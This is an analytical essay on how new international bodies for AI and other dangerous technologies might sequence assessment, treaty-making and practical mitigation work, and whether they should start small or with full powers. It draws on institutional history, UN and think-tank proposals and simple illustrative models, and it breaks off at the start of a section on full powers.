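# What new international bodies for dangerous technologies should do first

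## What a new international body does, and why the order matters

International bodies for dangerous technologies let states jointly manage risks that no state can contain alone. States have created them for nuclear energy, chemical weapons, gases that destroy the ozone layer and, recently, artificial intelligence (AI). A new body usually starts with a small staff and a limited budget, and its founders have to decide what the staff will do first.

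A new international body can carry out assessments, which are organised studies of a technology's risks meant to give states a shared account of the facts. The best-known body doing this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent IPCC report, drawing on 14,000 papers.

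A new international body can work on treaty-making, which means negotiating, signing and ratifying binding rules between states. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) did this when it helped governments reach the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer.

New bodies can instead start with mitigation, which is practical work that lowers a risk, such as setting safety standards, testing, inspecting, destroying weapons and responding to emergencies. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for air travel and monitors whether states adopt them. According to Ho and colleagues, states close their airspace to flights from places that lack the organization's certification.

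The three overlap. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities gives information about the risk, and it also helps reduce the risk if the developer then repairs the model.

### Mandate and capacity

A body's mandate is what its founding text allows or requires it to do, and its capacity is the staff, money, skills and access it has to do it. A body can be strong in one and weak in the other. An inspectorate might have the right to enter every large data centre in the world but only four employees, while a laboratory might have two hundred good engineers but no right to examine any models.

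The political scientist Julia Gray (2026) draws nearly the same distinction in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, separating troubled organisations whose member states will not authorise meaningful action from those whose members want action that the staff cannot deliver. Organisations of the first kind often keep meeting while their output shrinks. The two problems need different remedies, because more money or a new organisation chart does not settle a disagreement among governments or replace their consent.

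One of her cases is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to run the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. For some years the organisation was busy with the narrow task of allocating aid, monitoring national recoveries and coordinating economic policy. After the aid ran down, members tried and failed to negotiate a European free trade area, but they kept meeting. Extra economists would have done little for the organisation by then. A political decision in 1961 revived it by turning it into the OECD, with a new mission of policy coordination, data collection and country reviews.

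In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classed about 52 percent of international economic organisations since 1950 as alive and functioning, about 10 percent as essentially dead and nearly 38 percent as "zombies", which still exist but are not truly active. Organisations were more likely to be functioning if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy on their own. This is an association, and causation may run partly the other way, since good people prefer to join organisations that are already active. The sample also includes no weapons inspectorates. Still, it shows that international bodies commonly continue to exist on paper while doing very little.

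### From a text to a working office

A body founded by treaty comes into being slowly. Negotiators first adopt a text. South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) defines adoption as the act that establishes the treaty's form and content. Governments then sign the treaty, but this is usually not the final step. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, when a treaty requires ratification, a signature does not yet bind the state. It expresses willingness to continue the process and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

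A state consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. Between signing and ratifying, a government seeks any approval its constitution requires, often from a parliament, and passes the laws that give the treaty effect at home. A state that never signed can join later by accession, if the treaty permits it, with the same legal effect. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. The members usually have to wait until then to meet as a governing body, approve the first budget, appoint a head and let that person hire staff.

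Years can pass between signing a treaty and hiring the first inspector. In the meantime, founders can set up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that builds the organisation before the treaty enters into force, or they can agree to apply parts of the treaty provisionally.

Some international bodies are founded without a treaty of their own. The UN General Assembly created UNEP by resolution in 1972, as a subsidiary body within the UN system rather than a specialised agency. In *The Untold Story of the World's Leading Environment Institution*, Ivanova describes UNEP as meant to be nimble, fast and flexible, researching policy and establishing norms while other organisations carried out its recommendations. She disputes critics' long-standing claim that UNEP is deficient by design, and argues that it has delivered much, though not all, of its mandate.

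Looser arrangements exist too. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, distinguishes three legal forms:

- formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization (WHO);
- small secretariats that support an existing treaty;
- informal groups of states, such as the G7 and G20.

An international body can start informally and become more formal over time. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gradually developed into the World Trade Organization, and two of the scholars in the review, Erdélyi and Goldsmith, suggest a similar route for AI. The drawback of an informal body is that its members may not be bound by what they agree.

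### What the proposals for AI bodies contain

Proposals for an international body on AI predate 2023, when the idea became widely discussed. A 2013 paper by Wilson proposed a treaty on emerging technologies with an expert body attached, and in 2018 France and Canada envisaged a panel modelled on the IPCC. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for a counterpart of the IAEA to govern "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and the UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. Ho and colleagues published their paper that July, and Maas and Villalobos published theirs within months. Later discussion took much of its vocabulary from these two papers.

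Ho and colleagues, who included academics and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, grouped eight functions into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build agreement among experts on opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them, somewhat as Gavi, a public-private partnership, does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers, computing power and models for technical safety work, much as CERN, the European laboratory, does for physics.

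The paper describes what could go wrong with each. The Commission would have little settled research to summarise, and political interests could capture it. Standards could lag behind the technology, and states might not join. The Collaborative could spread dangerous systems along with useful ones. The Safety Project would need access to models that companies guard closely, and might draw safety researchers away from the firms that build the models.

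Maas and Villalobos worked from the other end. They collected 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models by function. Set against the three kinds of work, the two lists look like this:

| Kind of work | Models in LawAI's review | Institutions in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Treaty-making | Political consensus-building and norm-setting (in part) | None as its main task |
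| Mitigation | Coordination of policy and regulation; enforcement of standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response; international joint research (where it concerns safety) | Advanced AI Governance Organization; AI Safety Project |
| Mainly outside the three | Distribution of benefits or access | Frontier AI Collaborative |

This sorting is rough. Joint research produces knowledge as well as safeguards, and some research projects in LawAI's review don't aim at safety. Sharing benefits doesn't directly lower risk, but it can serve as an incentive. Ho and colleagues suggest offering countries access to safe AI systems if they accept stricter regulation.

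The treaty-making row has little in it. None of the eight functions that Ho and colleagues list is negotiating a treaty. Their Governance Organization might monitor compliance with a future agreement, but somebody else would have to conclude that agreement first. LawAI describes a model for bringing governments to political agreement, but the result is often soft law, meaning standards of behaviour that states accept without a legal duty. Most proposals of this type would give the job to existing forums such as the G20. The literature on what a new AI body should do has therefore mostly been about assessment and mitigation, with the treaty assumed, postponed or left to diplomats elsewhere.

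Neither paper sets out a full sequence, but Ho and colleagues say that consensus among a representative group of experts could be "a promising first step" towards predicting and responding to technological trends. They decline to argue that their grouping of functions is the best one. Maas and Villalobos found that most of the proposals were vague about how the institutions should be designed.

### How one kind of work prepares another

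The usual argument for a fixed order puts facts first, then rules, then inspection. Governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to accept costly limits on it, and Ho and colleagues expect that a standard-setting body would struggle to get its standards adopted without some global consensus on AI risks. Inspection depends on rules because inspectors need a legal right to enter facilities and see their records, which states grant by agreement. LawAI's review notes that the strength of a nuclear agency like the IAEA depends on supporting treaties and on incentives for states to take part.

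Each step in that chain can fail. LawAI's review warns that without decisive evidence about where AI is heading, a scientific body could stir up disagreement among researchers instead of settling it. Ho and colleagues judge that negotiations over verification, which means checking whether states do what they agreed to do, are always fraught and often unsuccessful. They cite the chemical weapons treaty as an example of the difficulty and the biological weapons treaty as an example of failure. A body that postpones its practical work until states have agreed on verification may therefore never start it.

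Practical work can also inform assessment and treaties. People who test models or advise national regulators learn what testers can measure, and negotiators need to know that before they write a limit into a treaty. Ho and colleagues imagine their Safety Project summarising research in the course of its laboratory work and gradually taking on the job of establishing consensus, so assessment would grow out of practical work. LawAI's review similarly notes that confidence-building measures, modest steps that make states' conduct more visible to one another, can create trust that later supports real restrictions.

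Logic alone does not settle the order, which depends largely on what is scarcest in a given case. If states lack facts, the first staff are best assigned to assessment. If states have the facts but fear being cheated, those staff are better assigned to agreed rules and inspection. If nobody yet knows how to inspect the technology, somebody has to practise inspecting it.

### What the first years fix

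A poor first choice matters more because founders can't easily undo it, as the WHO illustrates. Hanrieder (2015), in *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, traces the WHO's unusual structure to the bargain that states struck between 1946 and 1948. It has six regional offices, which have elected directors and are nearly autonomous from headquarters. An older organisation, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, was strong enough to shift the constitution in the regions' favour.

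The regions gained a say over reform, and allied member states defended them. Every director-general who wanted change needed the regions' cooperation and usually got it by giving them more powers. Each effort to adapt the structure, which had suited the politics of the 1940s, made it stronger. Evaluators blamed it for waste and poor coordination. Gro Harlem Brundtland, director-general from 1998 to 2003, tried to unify the organisation and failed. Attempts backed by powerful donors, including the United States, also failed.

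Membership can become fixed in the same way. Hanrieder's other example is the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members still hold the vetoes they took as victors of the Second World War. Ho and colleagues see a similar problem for AI. They say a small club of like-minded states decides faster and may be needed for urgent risks, but may then find outsiders harder to recruit. On budgets, *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, describes how officials use the design stage to add vetoes, oversight meetings and control over financing, so that governments can steer the staff for years afterwards.

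Reputation builds more slowly. Gowan (2025) reports that international organisations that survive their first three or four decades intact are likely to have the credibility to withstand later crises. He expects technical agencies such as the Universal Postal Union to do better than highly political bodies. That favours starting with useful technical work, although organisations that last thirty years may simply have been stronger from the start.

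The World Bank, by contrast, changed a great deal. States created it to finance post-war reconstruction, but the Marshall Plan soon took over that role. In Gray's account, the Bank concentrated on loans for infrastructure and energy projects through the 1950s and did little economic analysis. George Woods, its president from 1963 to 1968, then made research and policy analysis central to lending, and by the early 1970s the Bank was producing a large amount of both. These few cases suggest, but cannot prove, that votes, vetoes and regional power bases are harder to change than the content of an organisation's work. Even changing the content of the Bank's work took more than a decade and required a new president and new borrowers.

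The kinds of work can also run side by side. The IAEA both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Ho and colleagues call their Commission and Safety Project an obvious pairing, and the Carnegie Endowment paper expects several overlapping AI institutions rather than one. Priorities still matter when work runs in parallel, and often the practical question is which work gets money and staff first. The World Bank of the 1950s, for example, had economists but gave most of its attention to loans.

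Governments and scholars disagree about whether a new international body should start with assessment, treaty-making or mitigation. They also disagree about how much power it should have at first. Proposals range from a small office that can only advise to a body that can inspect and impose restrictions.

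## Should a new body assess, agree or act first?

Writers on international AI bodies give three answers. Some want an agreed account of the risks before anyone negotiates duties. Others want governments to sign a general treaty early and add duties as knowledge improves. A third group wants engineers to start on testing and emergency arrangements at once, while the studies and talks continue. Most would allow some of each kind of work.

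### Assess first

The case for starting with assessment is that governments rarely accept burdensome limits on a danger they doubt. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, call a shared, science-based picture of reality an important first step towards collective action. Their paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They claim that shared facts were necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, but not that such facts guarantee cooperation.

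Studying a problem also requires states to give up little sovereignty, because an assessment body reports on the facts and leaves policy choices to governments. In the IPCC, representatives of 195 member states approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a government can contest any sentence it dislikes. The work doesn't have to be expensive either. The IPI Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an arrangement in which national governments collect and analyse most of the data, while the UN supplies a common framework, collates the reports and asks follow-up questions. The WHO already monitors epidemic risks this way.

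The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts formed in October 2023, also started from assessment. Its interim report that December listed seven functions for international governance. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the press release for that report, mentions scanning the horizon for risks and supporting collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent. It presents the functions as tasks for a "potential institution". The final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), has seven recommendations under four headings, in this order:

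- common understanding: an independent scientific panel that reports every year;
- common ground: a policy dialogue twice a year, and an exchange for technical standards;
- common benefits: a network for training and shared computing, a global fund, and a framework for the data used to train AI;
- coherent effort: a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

The advisers wrote that the search for common ground should build on the common understanding the panel creates. They left "harder functions", including verification, enforcement and emergency response, for later, when AI might require more authority and money.

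The advisers did not recommend creating an international AI agency. After consultations, they concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. These judgements about evidence and politics in 2024 leave open whether such an agency would reduce the risk if states created it. The advisers named developments that might justify one later: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, or that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

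Assessing first causes delay, a problem the United Nations advisers acknowledged. They wrote that AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, so a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's new scientific panel on AI states in a heading that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. If so, a body that waits for settled findings may finish each study after developers have replaced the systems it covers. Companies also hold much of the most current data and guard it closely.

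Pouget and colleagues reply that the work needs two reports. Under their plan, the UN would run a broad assessment on a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved. A separate body would publish a report on advanced AI at least once a year. Independent scientists would control its text, and governments would be limited to tasks such as endorsing the list of questions. Pouget and colleagues also suggest that trusted intermediaries could filter and anonymise sensitive company data before scientists use it. The faster report had a precedent in the international scientific report on advanced AI that the British government commissioned at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. An interim version of that report was ready by the following May.

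But publishing the report faster does not make governments act on it faster. Governments use IPCC findings in their policies partly because they approved the wording, and the yearly report would lack that approval. Pouget and colleagues accept this, so they want both reports, and they want the UN to formally request the yearly one as an input to its own report.

### Agree first

The usual instrument for agreeing early is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, describes this as a two-step process. States used it for the ozone layer and for climate change. Supporters say the initial vagueness is useful because it lets governments commit to a process before they know enough to accept numerical limits. They then have a standing forum for negotiation,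 so they don't have to settle who meets, where and under what rules each time a new danger appears.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, outlines such a treaty. The convention would be short. Its single objective would be beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity. Under that objective, it would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. It would also set principles, such as making joint action strong enough to work while infringing on state sovereignty as little as possible. A Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of all member states, would guide the negotiation of protocols, and the convention would include procedures for reviewing progress and settling disputes. The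 paper advises leaving all other institutions to the protocols so that states can sign quickly. It sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects ranging from access to AI tools to military uses.

They want an early protocol on AI safety, because the possible harm is extreme, could come within a few years and threatens every state. It would sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Assessed risk to global public safety | Rule under the proposed protocol |
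|---|---|
| Negligible | No common international restriction |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

Five institutions would run this scheme. A council of governments would set the thresholds between tiers, and a scientific commission would estimate the risks of particular kinds of system. An agency would write the standards and monitor whether states apply them. The laboratory would do the work that the third tier forbids to everyone else, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, most systems would fall into the lower tiers and national regulators could handle them. If AI advanced quickly and nobody had learned to control it reliably,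 many of the most capable systems would move to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful ones.

The tiers separate the political question of how much risk a society should tolerate from the technical question of how much risk a particular AI system poses, which people often confuse. Negotiators can discuss the political question by comparing AI with other industries. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. The methods for answering the technical question are still immature, but governments could agree on the thresholds while scientists work on the measurements. Where the estimates differ, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have regulators use the most cautious one within a reasonable range.

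There is also a fairness argument for agreeing early. The drafters expect states to accept and keep promises to share AI's gains more readily if they make them before the gains exist. A government that doesn't know whether its companies will win can treat a sharing rule as insurance against their losing. Once its companies have won, the same rule costs it a known sum every year, so it will bargain to pay less. The drafters' example is the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to donate all profits above a very high level, such as one percent of the world's economic output.

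This argument weakens as the leaders pull ahead. Only a handful of actors have trained frontier AI models, according to another heading in the United Nations panel's preliminary report. The governments that host them can already guess which side of the bargain they would be on, but they know less about how large the gains will be or which companies will keep them. That leaves some room for an even-handed deal, though less than if every state started level.

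States may also endorse the aims of a framework convention, bring it into force, and then fail to agree on any protocol that burdens them. The Conference of the Parties would then be one of the "zombies" in Gray's count of international organisations. Negotiation takes time even when the duties are modest. The Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, launched a process for the first binding international treaty on AI in spring 2022 and then needed roughly two years of negotiation, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves list further obstacles. States would need ways to detect how others use computing power, and reliable tests for dangerous capabilities, and much of that technology is not ready. Governments would also have to want to join bodies that limit their own investments. They think that overcoming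 geopolitical rivalry will require "a strong shared understanding of the risks", so they accept the main premise of those who would assess first.

They answer that the two-step design limits the damage from any one disagreement, because states can sign the safety protocol while they still argue about money, and a core group can adopt it before others join. They add that governments which have already agreed on measures are less likely to respond badly in a sudden crisis. This is a good defence of the convention but a weaker one of the safety protocol. Governments could probably sign the general aims within a reasonable time, but those aims would not restrain anyone. The leading states have most reason to refuse the measures that would restrain them, such as giving one international laboratory a monopoly on the riskier systems.

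### Act first

People who would start with practical work point out that some useful tasks, such as testing models before their release, don't depend on a common view of the long-run danger. Through a shared system for reporting incidents, countries can warn each other about failures. Emergency contacts, meaning named officials who can reach their foreign counterparts at any hour, help governments stop an accident from spreading or being mistaken for an attack. States can start these tasks small and change them easily if they are badly designed, which is much harder with a treaty.

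Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, made this case in a PassBlue opinion essay, *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026). It was published as governments gathered in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. He distinguishes a demand side, where people receive and use AI, from a supply side, where companies produce, evaluate and release it. In his view, all the UN's substantive work is on the demand side, such as ethical guidelines, development goals and studies of social effects. On the supply side, he found no multilateral body with technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work, no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no shared infrastructure for reporting incidents across borders.

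He thinks time to change this is running out. Frontier laboratories and the governments that host them are settling the rules between themselves, and later decisions will tend to extend whatever arrangements exist. His example is a US export-control suspension that took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later the US Commerce Department authorised its release to about a hundred American institutions. The US government made both decisions, although the technology affects people everywhere. Digital Watch, a digital policy news service, similarly concluded from the US restrictions on the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that relying on a few foreign providers becomes a strategic weakness if even allied institutions can lose access overnight.

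Accascina proposes that member states authorise a small permanent evaluation unit under UN80, the UN's current reform programme. The UN would assemble the unit from assets it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre, and no new agency would be needed on the first day. It would invite the laboratories to extend to the unit the voluntary testing agreements they already honour in London and Washington. He asks why two countries should have this assurance and the other 191 should not. He argues that the laboratories would also benefit, because one multilateral evaluation could earn them trust beyond those two countries and spare them separate deals with many governments.

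Parts of this already exist. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023 without any treaty on AI testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UN's computing centre has at least some relevant experience. EPFL (2026), the technical university in Lausanne, announced that its researchers and the centre had jointly published a practical framework for evaluating the safety and reliability of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Publishing a framework is very different from examining an unreleased model inside a company. Outside AI, the United Nations advisers point to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 established in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty behind it, but its members review one another, and a bad review damages a country's reputation.

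The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) likewise puts a global framework for evaluating frontier AI first among its six proposed outcomes for the UN dialogue. But it recommends developing the framework through a diplomatic process lasting several years, whereas Accascina would start the unit and work out the rest later.

His unit would have no right to enter laboratories. The United States and China do most of the frontier development, and, as he admits, neither shows much interest in opening its laboratories to a multilateral presence. A company that shares a model voluntarily can also stop sharing it, perhaps when a test would matter most. Outsiders who examine a closed model might also leak it or expose it to theft. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, held workshops on the risks of different kinds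 of third-party access and on ways to reduce them. A host government worried about espionage would presumably find those risks harder to accept from a UN unit than from its own institute.

Accascina replies that in 1953 two rival powers held most nuclear capability, and any arrangement between them looked politically impossible. The IAEA was founded four years later because both had concluded that they would be safer if they could see into each other's programmes. The precedent supports him only in part. States founded the IAEA by negotiating a statute, so its history supports the case for early agreement at least as well. The United Nations advisers also warn against taking the comparison too far. Nuclear programmes use specific materials and well-defined processes, largely under state control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The advisers expect AI weapons to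 be neither expensive nor hard to hide. It is easier to accept Accascina's smaller claim that a UN unit could start by invitation, with whatever access it gets, and learn whether the laboratories will cooperate. A few refusals would do the UN little harm, and negotiators would learn from them which rights of access a treaty has to contain.

### Delay against error: an illustration

The dispute over whether to assess or act first is about two risks. A body that acts before it understands a danger may adopt a bad rule, but if it studies the danger first, a disaster may happen that early action would have prevented. A small calculation can show how these risks trade off, using invented numbers that are not estimates for AI.

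Suppose an assessment takes T years and removes a chance q of adopting a mistaken rule that would cost W. Acting now would prevent a loss L, which otherwise has a chance h of happening in any one year. The chance of getting through one year safely is then 1 − h, and through T years (1 − h)^T. The chance that the loss happens during the study is what remains, 1 − (1 − h)^T. Assessing first is better if

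qW > (1 − (1 − h)^T) L

Let q be 0.4, W be 10 and L be 100. The left side is then 4, the expected cost of error that the study avoids. The right side, the expected cost of waiting, depends on how long the study takes and how dangerous each year is:

| Length of assessment | Cost of waiting at h = 0.01 | Cost of waiting at h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 years | 2.97 | 5.88 |
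| 5 years | 4.90 | 9.61 |

If the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent, the risk over a three-year assessment is 2.97 percent, which is less than the 4 percentage points gained by studying first. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the three-year risk rises to 5.88 percent, and studying first becomes the worse choice. The two options are equal at a yearly risk of about 1.35 percent. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk to within half a percentage point, so two careful people could agree on every other number here and still disagree about whether to study first.

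The length of a study matters as much as the level of risk. In both columns, a one-year study is worth waiting for and a five-year study is not. This is a reason to prefer the yearly report that Pouget and colleagues propose to the IPCC's cycle of five to seven years. Negotiation adds to the wait. If states study for three years and then negotiate for two before they have any protection, the five-year row applies, and studying first no longer makes sense at a yearly risk of 1 percent, as it did with a three-year wait.

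The inequality depends on strong assumptions, including that the yearly risk stays constant and the loss can happen only once. It also depends on early action preventing the whole loss; if it prevented only half, 5.88 would fall to 2.94 and assessing first would again be better. The study is assumed to cost nothing and always catch the mistake, and the bad rule is assumed to do its full harm, W, with no chance of repeal after a year or two. That last assumption is reasonable for a treaty but much less so for a testing programme. If a testing unit could correct its mistakes early enough to halve their harm, the left side would drop to 2, and acting first would be better over three years even at the lower risk.

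The calculation also assumes that assessment and action cannot run in parallel. If they can, a body could start testing now, study the results and revise its methods, and much of the dilemma would disappear. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that governments can pursue several goals at once, and the UN advisers wanted a single small office to support both the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. In practice, the number of people who can do the work limits how much can be done at once. When Pouget and colleagues considered asking the national AI safety institutes to produce the yearly report, they warned that it might divert resources from the institutes' core tasks. A new body with a handful of specialists would face a similar problem, because the people writing its assessment could not test models at the same time.

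## Should it begin small or with full powers?

Founding a bigger body is one way to address a shortage of specialists. Whether that is wise depends partly on what people mean by "small", since a body can be small in membership, mandate or capacity.

### Few members, a narrow mandate or little capacity

A body can be small in one way and large in another. START I, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, began with only those two governments, but its verification included hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The AI office that the UN's advisers proposed in 2024 would have had a small staff but served nearly every government in the world.

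The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) began with the narrow task of DNA synthesis screening, though its name covers a large part of modern biology. Screening means checking orders for custom-made DNA so that suppliers don't send dangerous sequences to the wrong customer. A body like this can become useful to a few companies and laboratories before anyone settles how to govern the rest of the field.

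Founders who eventually want a strong body should worry more about starting with a narrow mandate than with a small staff, because powers are usually harder to add later. Hiring more staff usually takes a budget decision, while each new member of a treaty body must ratify or accede to the treaty. Adding powers often means amending the founding text, which members that like the existing limits can resist.

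### Starting with the states that are willing

The UN's advisers declined to recommend an international AI agency in 2024. Chesterman and Hall, who both took part in that process, called for one in July 2026 in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Their proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would keep a global evidence base, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build regulatory capacity, and host a trusted forum for information about frontier risks. It would not license every model.

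They would start with a coalition of committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies rather than wait for a universal treaty, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". The coalition would build legitimacy over time. Their candidates for it include the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but would not delay the start for them.

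So this agency would have few members, fairly broad tasks, and little power to compel anyone. Much of its work suits that design. For example, twenty governments can agree on a common form for incident reports without American or Chinese approval. The forum for frontier risks is harder because, like Accascina's testing unit, it would depend on the goodwill of American and Chinese companies.

Mark Robinson would start with the United States and China, the two states that Chesterman and Hall would leave until later. He is an adviser to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose profile, *Mark Robinson*, credits him with negotiating 74 trade and procurement arrangements for ITER, the international nuclear fusion project. *Why the World Needs an International AI Agency*, an EIN Presswire press release about a podcast interview, describes his two-phase plan. The two countries would first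 agree on the use of AI in nuclear command systems, possibly by 2028. Once they trusted each other, the arrangement could expand into a UN-backed agency with a director general, a board of governors and about 70 staff. He compares this to the IAEA's beginnings, which he regards as modest.

The release gives no breakdown of the 70 posts, so the number is only a rough indication of size. Seventy people could test models and write an annual report, but they could not inspect much. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. With that many AI sites, each employee would have ten to look after, even if all 70 did nothing else. Robinson also recalls that the 21-page ITER agreement took 20 years to negotiate. He means this as a lesson in patience, but it fits badly with his warning that time to shape global rules is quickly running out.

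Both plans keep early costs low and let skeptical states watch the body work before they join. They differ on which states must take part from the start.

### Admitting members in order of willingness

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observed that many multilateral organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include, and gave a formal argument that this can be rational. If the keenest states write the rules and admit the others later, cooperation can end up deeper than if all the states write the rules together.

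In a hypothetical example, five states must agree on one common rule, where 0 means no rule and higher numbers mean stricter rules. The states prefer strictness levels of 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1, and each votes for whichever option is closer to its own preference.

Under majority rule, the members settle on the middle preference, which is 6 when all five states vote. Only the two strictest states would vote to tighten the rule to 8, and only the two most reluctant would vote to loosen it to 3. If the first three states found the body alone, the middle preference is 8. Under unanimity, the members start from no rule and tighten it until one of them objects, which happens at 1 with all five states and at 6 with only the first three.

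| Founders | Voting rule | Strictness agreed | Total across the five states | Least restrained state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Majority | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| First three | Majority | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| All five | Unanimity | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| First three | Unanimity | 6 | 18 | 0 |

The last two columns assume that states outside the body don't restrain themselves at all.

Now suppose the two reluctant states join the first three. If the body keeps majority rule and gives newcomers full votes, the middle preference is 6 again, so the reluctant states and the state that prefers 6 vote the rule down from 8 to 6. The founders have gained only a few years of the stricter rule. Under unanimity, the rule stays at 6, because any founder can veto loosening it. When all five states founded the body together, the same veto power kept the rule down at 1.

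Founders can get some of this protection without giving everyone a veto. They could decide by simple majority among themselves and require two-thirds for any change after the others join. With five members, two-thirds means four votes, so the three states that want to loosen a rule of 8 could not do it alone. The founders could also make acceptance of the existing rule a condition of entry, or admit a reluctant state only after its preferences have changed.

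But a body with a well-protected rule is less attractive to join. Suppose a state loses one point for every step between the rule and its own preference. The state that prefers 3 would lose 3 points by joining a body with a rule of 6, and 5 points if the rule were 8. The state that prefers 1 would lose 5 and 7. Neither will join unless membership brings benefits that outweigh the loss, such as access to markets or technology. A founding coalition must therefore offer outsiders something they cannot get elsewhere.

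How much it matters if a state stays out depends on the kind of danger. With gases that destroy the ozone layer, every tonne adds to the damage, so the total is a reasonable measure. By that measure, the small club does far better than the universal body under unanimity (18 against 5) but worse under majority rule (24 against 30). With a technology that could harm everyone if a single developer lost control of it, the least restrained capable state matters most. Both small clubs score zero on that measure, while even the weak universal rule scores 1.

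Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, think that advanced AI belongs to this second kind. They estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but a coalition without either country would restrain almost none of the leading developers.

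The historical evidence for admitting members in sequence is mixed. Gilligan (2004) pointed out that some of the best-known post-war bodies didn't select their members this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) admitted India in 1948, although it was among the world's most protectionist states, and made it easy for members' former colonies to join. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, and its founders did not seem concerned with limiting membership to supporters of stable exchange rates.

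*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from their size and distance, to estimate how much GATT and the World Trade Organization increased trade. Both had the strongest effect when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined and eventually became statistically insignificant. That fits the idea that wide membership dilutes cooperation, but late joiners may have differed from the founders in other ways, and two trade bodies are weak evidence for a general rule about institutions.

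The trade-off also depends on every member having to follow the same rule. A body could instead hold its most willing members to a strict standard and admit others on easier terms. This works well enough when the harm depends on members' combined activity, but badly when one lightly regulated member could cause the whole disaster.

### The case for full powers

The main worry about a small body is that it may reassure people without protecting them. Once an agency exists, a minister can point to it when voters ask what the government is doing about AI, and the pressure for anything stronger may fade. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, so it remains a plausible suspicion. MIRI argues more specifically that controls on AI only work as a set.

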